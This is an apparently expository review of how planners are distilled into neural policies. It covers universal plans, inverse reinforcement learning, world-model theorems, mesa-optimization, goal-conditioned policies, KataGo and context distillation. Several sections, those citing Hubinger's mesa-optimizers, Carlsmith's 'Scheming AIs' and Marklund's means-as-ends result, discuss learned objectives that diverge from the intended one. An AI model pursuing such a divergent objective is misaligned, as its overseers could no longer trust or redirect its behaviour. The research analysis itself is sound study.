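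David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently without planning in the classical sense. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later found that universal plans for N blocks grow as N³, while the number of possible situations grows roughly as N^N. For nine blocks, N³ is 729 and N^N is about 387 million. The plans stay small because they use variables, so one rule about "the block on top of the one you need" can apply to any block.

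Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, universal plans can't always be small, fast and complete, even by a weak standard of completeness.

Ginsberg's objection is a strong argument against literal tables, but it doesn't show that an imitator needs an objective, because general rules can also be much shorter than a table. Ginsberg also didn't object to preparing for every reasonably likely situation, which may be all a network needs to do well on ordinary test positions. The pressure to represent an objective is greatest when situations vary so much that no manageable set of rules covers them.

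### Different objectives, identical data

Even if a network does learn an objective, it may be the wrong one. Three planners with different objectives can produce the same training table for the corridor:

| Planner's objective | Door shut, no key | Key in hand | Door already open, no key, square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | left | right | right |
| Carry the key out through the exit | left | right | left |
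| Have the key | left | right | left |

The last planner has no reason to go anywhere once it has the key, so we assume it goes right whenever its options are equally good. The training table covers only the situations in the first two action columns, where all three planners agree. If the door starts shut, anyone who reaches the exit must have picked up the key.

Examples with an open door would distinguish the first planner from the other two. A reversed corridor, with the key on the far right and the exit on the far left, would distinguish the last two. Once it had the key, the planner that wanted to leave with it would go left, while the planner that only wanted to have it would stay on the right. More varied data can rule out wrong objectives, but only if it includes situations where the objectives lead to different actions. Horde chess had the same problem, because a habit of capturing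 pieces served both the old aim and the new one.

Working out an agent's objective from its behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Different objectives can explain the same behavior, but some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can resolve much of the rest by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann study a harder case, in which the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans.

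They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state. The "planner" p is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, however irrational. If the observed policy is π, the pair fits whenever p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes them fit. Three extreme explanations are always available:

- The planner ignores its reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
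- The planner takes whichever action earns the most immediately, and the reward is 1 for each action in π and 0 for all others.
- The planner takes whichever action earns the least immediately, and the reward is −1 for each action in π and 0 for all others.

In the corridor, the second explanation treats going left without the key as an end in itself.

An observer can't reject these explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair of planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, and the extreme pairs need little more than that, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the exit and plans well from one that wants to avoid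 the exit and always chooses the worst possible action. For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation would be longer than the extreme ones, because it would have to describe our many biases in detail.

The result is less of a problem for compiled policies, because developers usually know how the planner works and can rule out, for example, that Stockfish is trying to lose and failing. The result also leaves open what the shortest program for π computes. If π comes from a chess engine, the shortest program may well search for checkmate. That program would contain a definition of checkmate even if someone described the whole of it as "a planner that ignores its reward".

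### When must an agent contain a world model?

The argument from brevity was that an imitator should learn an objective and a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the world-model part for some agents. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

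The agent receives its goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach some state now, next or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has *depth* n, and a goal can also offer a choice between two sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a *regret bound*:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

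The proof shows how to extract the world model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a push opens a stuck door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this probability from the agent's choices. The experimenter offers the agent two goals, each of which involves pushing the door on ten separate occasions. The agent achieves the first if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The agent's action reveals which goal it has chosen.

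The median number of openings is seven, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r" for r up to 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability is between about 0.64 (7/11) and 0.73 (8/11). With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.70. The experimenter can repeat this for every other action and state.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

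√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the stuck door, an agent with δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.10 at depth 50 and at most 0.03 at depth 500. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 gives an error below 0.03 if it meets its bound at depth 5,000. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate world model if it does even moderately well on very deep goals compared with the best possible policy.

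The need for a world model comes from these deeper goals. An agent that only has to reach a state in the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of the probabilities.

Another test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As agents trained on more experience, they could handle deeper goals, and the error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

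The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem would also apply to a huge table that lists a good action for every history and goal.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that an agent has learned a goal, because the experimenter supplies the goals. Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal. Richens and colleagues use a policy and its goals to find the world model, by changing the goal and observing how the agent's choices change. A network that imitates a planner with one fixed goal has no input for a different goal, so their method can't be applied to it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a network must represent its goal, or even that it must contain a world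 model. There is evidence that one network, Leela, looks ahead and represents some consequences of its moves, but it comes from experiments on the network's activations rather than from the theorem.

### Changing the world and testing it in pieces

An earlier theorem, from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents whose goal stays fixed while the world changes. The agents know what has changed and have to adapt. Suppose an agent predicts from a patient's temperature whether the patient has a certain illness. If many people start to take a drug that suppresses fever, a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence of health. If the illness spreads, fevers become more common. An agent that adjusts correctly to all such changes must contain the information that the illness causes the fever and not the other way around.

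Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can reconstruct almost any causal model of this kind from an agent's optimal policies across a large enough set of changes. Nearly optimal policies give an approximate model. This seems closer to a fixed-goal imitator's situation. But the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, so it doesn't apply to moves in chess or the corridor. It also assumes the observer already knows the agent's objective.

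Both theorems require good performance across a wide range of cases. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2025 regret bound is hard to meet. It proves that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from only the current state and goal will break any such bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can compound. If an agent's chance of completing a step is 1% lower than the best possible, its chance of completing 500 such steps in a row is less than 1% of the best possible.

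Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices determine an accurate estimate of the transition's probability, even if it makes mistakes elsewhere. For the stuck door, with δ = 0.1 and depth 50, their limit on the error is 0.04 instead of 0.10. Their algorithm compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can confirm what the agent has learned only about parts of the world that are already known.

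### Does training favor search or heuristics?

These theorems set minimum requirements for certain agents, but a network may learn more than the minimum. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs a search, and analyze when training is likely to produce one. They call the objective that guides this search the *mesa-objective*. In a compiled policy, the mesa-objective could differ from both the planner's objective and the training loss. For example, a network that searched for ways to win pieces could match many choices of a planner that aims for checkmate.

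In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of what training favors. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of possible networks. It can spend x bits on building a search procedure and divide the rest among heuristics for N kinds of situation. If the search procedure contributes f(x) bits in each situation, the total for each kind of situation is

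(P − x)/N + f(x)

For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 500 of them and contributes 30 bits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics alone give 100 bits each, while search plus heuristics gives 50 + 30 = 80. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone give 10 and the combination gives 5 + 30 = 35. Search becomes worthwhile as situations become more varied, because the network can reuse it in all of them.

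Hubinger and colleagues also expect a bias toward simple networks to favor search, because a search procedure can represent a complicated policy compactly. Pressure to compute quickly favors heuristics. Distilling a planner into a network applies both pressures, because the network must match the planner's choices in millions of varied positions with only one forward pass for each.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes similar pressures in his report *Scheming AIs*. Having to adapt to many environments favors explicit *instrumental reasoning* (working out which actions would achieve a goal), while having to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favors heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets.

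Carlsmith doubts, however, that a network must have either a clear goal or none. A system with "clean" goal-directedness stores its goal in one part and works out how to achieve it in another, so changing the stored goal would redirect all of its abilities. In "messy" goal-directedness, goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in many heuristics. Carlsmith's example from games is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which adapts to many situations in ways that help it win but is brittle in others.

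The Sokoban network fits the messy description fairly well, since it plans, yet researchers have not been able to find and reverse a stored objective in it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Neither account can be used to predict how varied training must be before a network learns to search.

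### When a means becomes an end

A messy network may treat many of the planner's means, such as keeping the king safe or picking up the key, as good in themselves. This can be harmful even if the means usually lead to the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small confusion between the two can lead to the worst possible result.

Their example has three states, which we can name after a version of the corridor with repeated rounds. The agent waits for a round to begin, then stands on the square with the key, then reaches the exit and goes back to waiting. It can stay on the key square indefinitely. The true rewards are 0 for each step of waiting, −1 for each step on the key square and a large number for the exit. Suppose the exit is worth 100 and each step of waiting has a 1% chance of leading to the key square.

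The best policy is to keep moving. An average round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Entering the key square loses a point, but the square has a high *value*, which includes the rewards that follow. The table gives each state's value relative to waiting, along with a faulty reward made of 95% true reward and 5% value.

| State | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
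| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key square | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Exit | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the faulty reward, an agent that stays on the key square earns 3.9 per step. An agent that repeatedly goes through the exit earns about 1.0 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting. The best policy for the faulty reward is therefore to stay on the key square forever. The true reward for that policy is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

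Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures in more complex environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit or stay in.

A common way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. People choose which of two short clips of behavior they prefer, and the algorithm treats the choice as based only on the rewards within each clip. But someone may prefer the clip that ends on the key square because the exit comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and every clip is a single step, the algorithm can learn the states' values in place of their rewards. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

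A planner can still use values to choose its next move, by moving toward the state with the highest value. The mistake is to let an agent collect that value again on every step. A network that only copies the planner's moves avoids this problem in familiar situations, because the planner always left the key square and the network learns to leave it too. The problem could arise if developers infer a reward from the planner's choices and train an agent to maximize it, or if the network itself learns to search for ways to keep the key.

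## Can the goal be kept as an input to the policy?

A network that copies a planner with one fixed aim has no way to receive a new one. Developers can give it one by supplying the goal as an input, along with the situation. A *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g. To train one, developers run the planner with many different goals and record which goal it had each time. The network then minimizes

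the average, over the recorded examples (s, g, a), of −log π_θ(a | s, g)

This is the ordinary imitation loss with one more input. In the corridor, a planner on square 2 without the key goes left if the goal is the exit and right if the goal is the charging point on square 3. A network that ignored the goal would get one of these examples wrong, so the loss now gives it a reason to use the goal. (The theorem about world models in goal-driven agents applies to policies of this kind.)

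### Relabeling a run with the goal it reached

Running a planner for every goal is expensive, and for some tasks no planner exists. Hindsight relabeling gets examples for many goals from runs that may have failed at their own. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, the developer of Gapps. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, made it popular with a simple procedure for reinforcement learning:

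1. The agent receives a goal and acts. It gets a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches the goal, so a failed run contains nothing but −1s.
2. The algorithm stores each step of the run with the original goal.
3. It stores each step again with a goal that the run did reach, such as its final state, and recalculates the reward.
4. The agent trains on both copies.

The third step is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.

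In one test, the agent had to turn one row of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states. With relabeling, a simulated robot arm learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target almost perfectly, while the same algorithm without relabeling learned none of these tasks. Relabeling each step with four or eight states from later in the same run worked best.

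Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped the rewards and returned to imitation. They treat every run as a successful demonstration of how to get to wherever it went. For each state s_t in a run and each later state s_{t+h}, the training example is

state s_t, goal s_{t+h}, steps remaining h → action a_t

A run with 50 states gives 1,225 examples. The network learns to imitate them, acts again with new goals, and trains on those runs too.

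Take the planner's run from square 2 to the exit, which goes left for the key and then right four times. Its six states give 15 examples. Five of them start on square 2 without the key, and if a goal names only a square, they look like this:

| Relabeled goal | Steps remaining | Recorded action | First move of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 1 | left | left |
| Square 2 | 2 | left | none needed |
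| Square 3 | 3 | left | right |
| Square 4 | 4 | left | left |
| Square 5 | 5 | left | left |

The example for square 3 teaches a detour. The planner passed through that square on its way back from the key, so the example includes fetching the key, which isn't needed to reach the square. Ghosh and colleagues don't count this as a mistake, because they measure only whether the agent is at the goal when time runs out. They acknowledge that their method could learn roundabout routes, but it learned fairly direct ones in their five simulated tasks. Hindsight experience replay does penalize the detour, because it subtracts a point for every extra step. *Rethinking Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL* (Yang et al.) describes a later version of the imitation method that gives better actions more weight. This version consistently beat the original on fixed datasets.

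### Distilling a planner for many goals

Relabeling depends on what the agent happened to do. *Imitating Graph-Based Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) adds a planner that combines pieces of different runs. The planner selects spread-out states the agent has visited, links those that seem only a few steps apart, and finds the shortest path through the links to the goal. Earlier methods used such a path only while acting, by giving the policy the nearest waypoint as its goal.

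Kim and colleagues also use the path for training. If the waypoints after the current state are l₂ to l_N, where l_N is the final goal g, they add a penalty equal to

the average, over k from 2 to N, of ‖π(s, g) − π(s, l_k)‖²

Here π(s, g) is a continuous action, such as motor commands. Training adjusts the action for the final goal to match the actions for the waypoints, which are usually more reliable because the waypoints are closer. In the corridor, the policy's action for "reach the exit" would move toward its action for "get the key". The waypoints would have to include the key as well as the square, because a waypoint of only "square 3" would lead the agent to move right.

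The method helped most in difficult mazes. In a large U-shaped one, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal 57.41% of the time after a million steps, compared with 19.08% under the planning method that the new one extends. Both methods used the planner during the test, and the new one also let the robot skip some waypoints. In another U-shaped maze, Kim and colleagues removed the planner after training and gave the policy only the final goal, and it still performed competitively. The policy had therefore absorbed some of the planner's guidance for more than one goal. But the penalty compares only actions, so the policy doesn't have to output the waypoint it is heading for or a reason for choosing it.

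### A Go network that receives the rules

KataGo, the Go program that lost to the ring attacks, shows how useful such inputs can be in a game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo learns from its own search. Its network also takes the rules as input, including *komi*, the points White gets as compensation for moving second.

Komi changes what counts as winning. Suppose Black is on course to finish five points ahead on the board. Black is winning if the komi is 0.5 and should play safe, but is losing if it is 7.5 and has to take risks. The stones are the same either way, so a network that didn't receive the komi couldn't distinguish the two cases.

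According to *AI Training*, a discussion on a Go forum, KataGo's training games use random komi, random rule sets and boards from 7-by-7 to 19-by-19. A small percentage are deliberately unfair, with no komi, double komi or something more extreme. KataGo also has switches for details such as a half-point bonus for the first player to pass. One network can therefore handle these variations without retraining, whereas Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero network for each chess variant.

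The inputs are reliable only for what the training games covered. Around the start of 2021, KataGo's developers corrected its version of the Japanese rules for a type of position called double ko death. According to KataGo's rules page, networks trained before the correction may still misjudge these positions, even in the updated program.

Kill-all Go, which has a more extreme aim, also required new training. Black starts with a large advantage and has to keep the entire board, while White tries to make a living group anywhere. A komi near 360 would express this aim, since the board has 361 points, but the version on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page uses a specially trained network and encodes komi differently.

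### Asking for a score

A user can also ask a policy to earn a given reward rather than reach a given state. *RvS* (2021) covers both cases with one formula, π(a | s, ω), where the outcome ω is either a state to reach or an average reward to earn. The network trains on past runs, each labeled with the outcome that followed. After training, the user asks for a high reward.

This sounds like planning, but Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that it is closer to selective memory. The *return* R is the total reward of a run. With unlimited data, the policy becomes

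π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

where β(a | s) is how often the past runs chose action a in state s, and the fraction is larger for actions that were more often followed by R. The policy repeats whatever tended to come before the requested return, even if the return was luck.

Suppose action A always gives a return of 0.9, while B gives 1 in one run out of ten and 0 otherwise. Each action appears in half of the past runs. If the user asks for a return of 1, the policy always chooses B, because A never gives exactly 1. Its average return is then 0.1, instead of the 0.9 it would get from A.

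Asking for 0.9 would fix this, but sometimes no request works. Suppose action A returns 1 with probability 0.9 and action B returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise return 0. If the past runs chose A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, successful runs with each action make up 9% of all runs. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses A and B equally often and averages 0.5, although always choosing A would average 0.9.

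Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works well if actions have nearly predictable results, the requested return occurs often enough in the data, and each reward the agent collects is subtracted from the requested return. Even then, the method can't in general join the start of one run to the end of another. Suppose one run in the corridor fetches the key and then wanders, while another starts with the key and reaches the exit. Neither run leaves square 2 without the key and then reaches the exit, but a planner could combine the two into one that does.

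When there are several objectives, the user can request a return for each, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Other methods let the user set weights, such as 70% for speed and 30% for saving energy. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) point out in *TORA* that policies trained with weights as inputs can do poorly on weights they haven't seen, and that adding an objective means retraining the policies.

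Their own system trains a separate *diffusion model* for each objective. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a planned sequence of states remains. At each step, the system combines the models' outputs:

ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_mε_m

where ε_i is the noise that model i would remove and w_i is the user's weight for its objective. Another network then finds the actions that lead from one planned state to the next. The user can change the weights at any time, and developers can add an objective by training one more model. The system performed about as well as methods that needed the weights during training. However, it still generates a plan whenever it acts, so it keeps its objectives adjustable partly by giving up the speed of a compiled policy.

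### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers of language models sometimes remove an input that states the goal instead of keeping it. A system prompt contains instructions for how a model should behave, and anyone with access can edit them. But a long prompt makes every response slower and more expensive. *Context distillation*, introduced in 2021, trains the model to respond as if the prompt were present, so that developers can leave it out.

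*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an on-policy version, in which a teacher with extra information judges the student's own responses, as in the training on records of game search. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use a prompt as the extra information. The student writes a response y to a question x without seeing the prompt c. Training then minimizes

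the average, over the tokens of y, of KL(π_θ(· | x, y_<t), π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t))

where y_<t is the response so far. The student thus learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that has read the prompt.

The table shows accuracy on medical questions with a prompt written for such questions. The models in the last two columns no longer see the prompt.

| Model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Trained on the teacher's responses | Trained on its own responses |
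|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The trained models beat even the untrained ones that had the prompt, probably because training also gave them practice at the task. The on-policy version caused less forgetting. After on-policy training on a safety prompt, a smaller model scored about four points higher on medical questions than one trained the older way.

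Ye and colleagues also had models write notes on their own attempts at small games, then distilled the notes. In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 9.4% of the time without notes, 48.4% with notes in the prompt and 53.9% after distillation. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the version that scored highest on the test.

One of the notes for another game, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, recommends moving right and then down to the third row. While the note is in the prompt, a developer can delete it when the goal moves. Once the note has been distilled into the model, the developer has to retrain the model or add a new instruction and hope that it overrides the learned behavior. Deliberative alignment also removes its written rules from the prompt, but the model still writes reasoning that may mention them.

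Putting the old prompt back after training can lower accuracy, even if the prompt raised it before. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this in 14 combinations of models and tasks. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy, and the models got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. Before training, a medical prompt raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it.

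The most dramatic figure comes from the game with the holes, where one model, with the prompt, lost 41.2% of the games it had won without it. Much of this could be chance, because the model chose its moves partly at random. It won 63.8% of games without the prompt and 52.6% with it. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, about 47% of the wins would have turned into losses. The drop in the overall win rate is better evidence of harm.

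The researchers reduced the problem by adding a loss that trains the model to give the same response with the prompt as it gives without it. On the medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B then scored about 75% with or without the prompt. But the loss also teaches the model to disregard the prompt. In one case where the prompt still helped, the win rate with it fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. Wang, Chen and colleagues restored only the original prompts, so we don't know how well these models would follow an edited one.

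### Swapping the goal

Keeping the goal as an input doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it. If the goal is the same in every training example, the network can ignore it without increasing the loss. The language models that learned chess with "checkmate" in their instructions seem to have done something like this. Relabeling helps because it supplies other goals even when the agent always pursues the same one. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that relabeling worked in this situation, but the agent learned faster if its own goals varied too.

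A policy can also use familiar goals correctly and fail on new ones, like the policies that did poorly with unfamiliar weights. It may also respond to the goal but keep an intermediate habit that served every goal in training. Suppose the corridor forks at square 4, just beyond the door, and leads to a north exit and a south exit. If these exits are the only training goals, the policy has to use the goal to choose a branch at the fork. But every run that starts without the key begins by fetching it, so the policy can learn to fetch the key whatever the goal is.

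A goal-swap test would keep the state fixed, change only the goal, and compare the policy's action with the planner's. It takes three swaps to find all three failures:

| State | Change of goal | Planner's new action | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork, with the key | North exit to south exit | Turn south | Turns north | It ignores the goal |
| At the fork, with the key | North exit to charging point on square 3 | Go back left | Turns toward an exit | It can't use an unfamiliar goal |
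| Square 2, no key, door shut | North exit to charging point on square 3 | Go right | Goes left for the key | It has kept a habit |

The last result is evidence of a habit only if the policy passed the second test. Otherwise, the policy may not have learned what the charging point is. As with Horde, the test also has to use states where the two goals require different actions.

A policy that passes all three tests still lets a user change the goal, but it may not retain how each action serves that goal. If the door is already open and the goal is the familiar north exit, the goal input contains nothing new, and the policy may still make an unnecessary trip for the key.

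*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* describes a way to keep a little more of the chain. The network learns to predict waypoints from the same relabeled runs, then acts toward a waypoint instead of the final goal. In several common settings, this let agents reach more goals with the same data. In the corridor, such a network could predict the key as its next waypoint. But it would have learned this because earlier runs to the exit passed through square 1, and it might predict the key even when the door is open.
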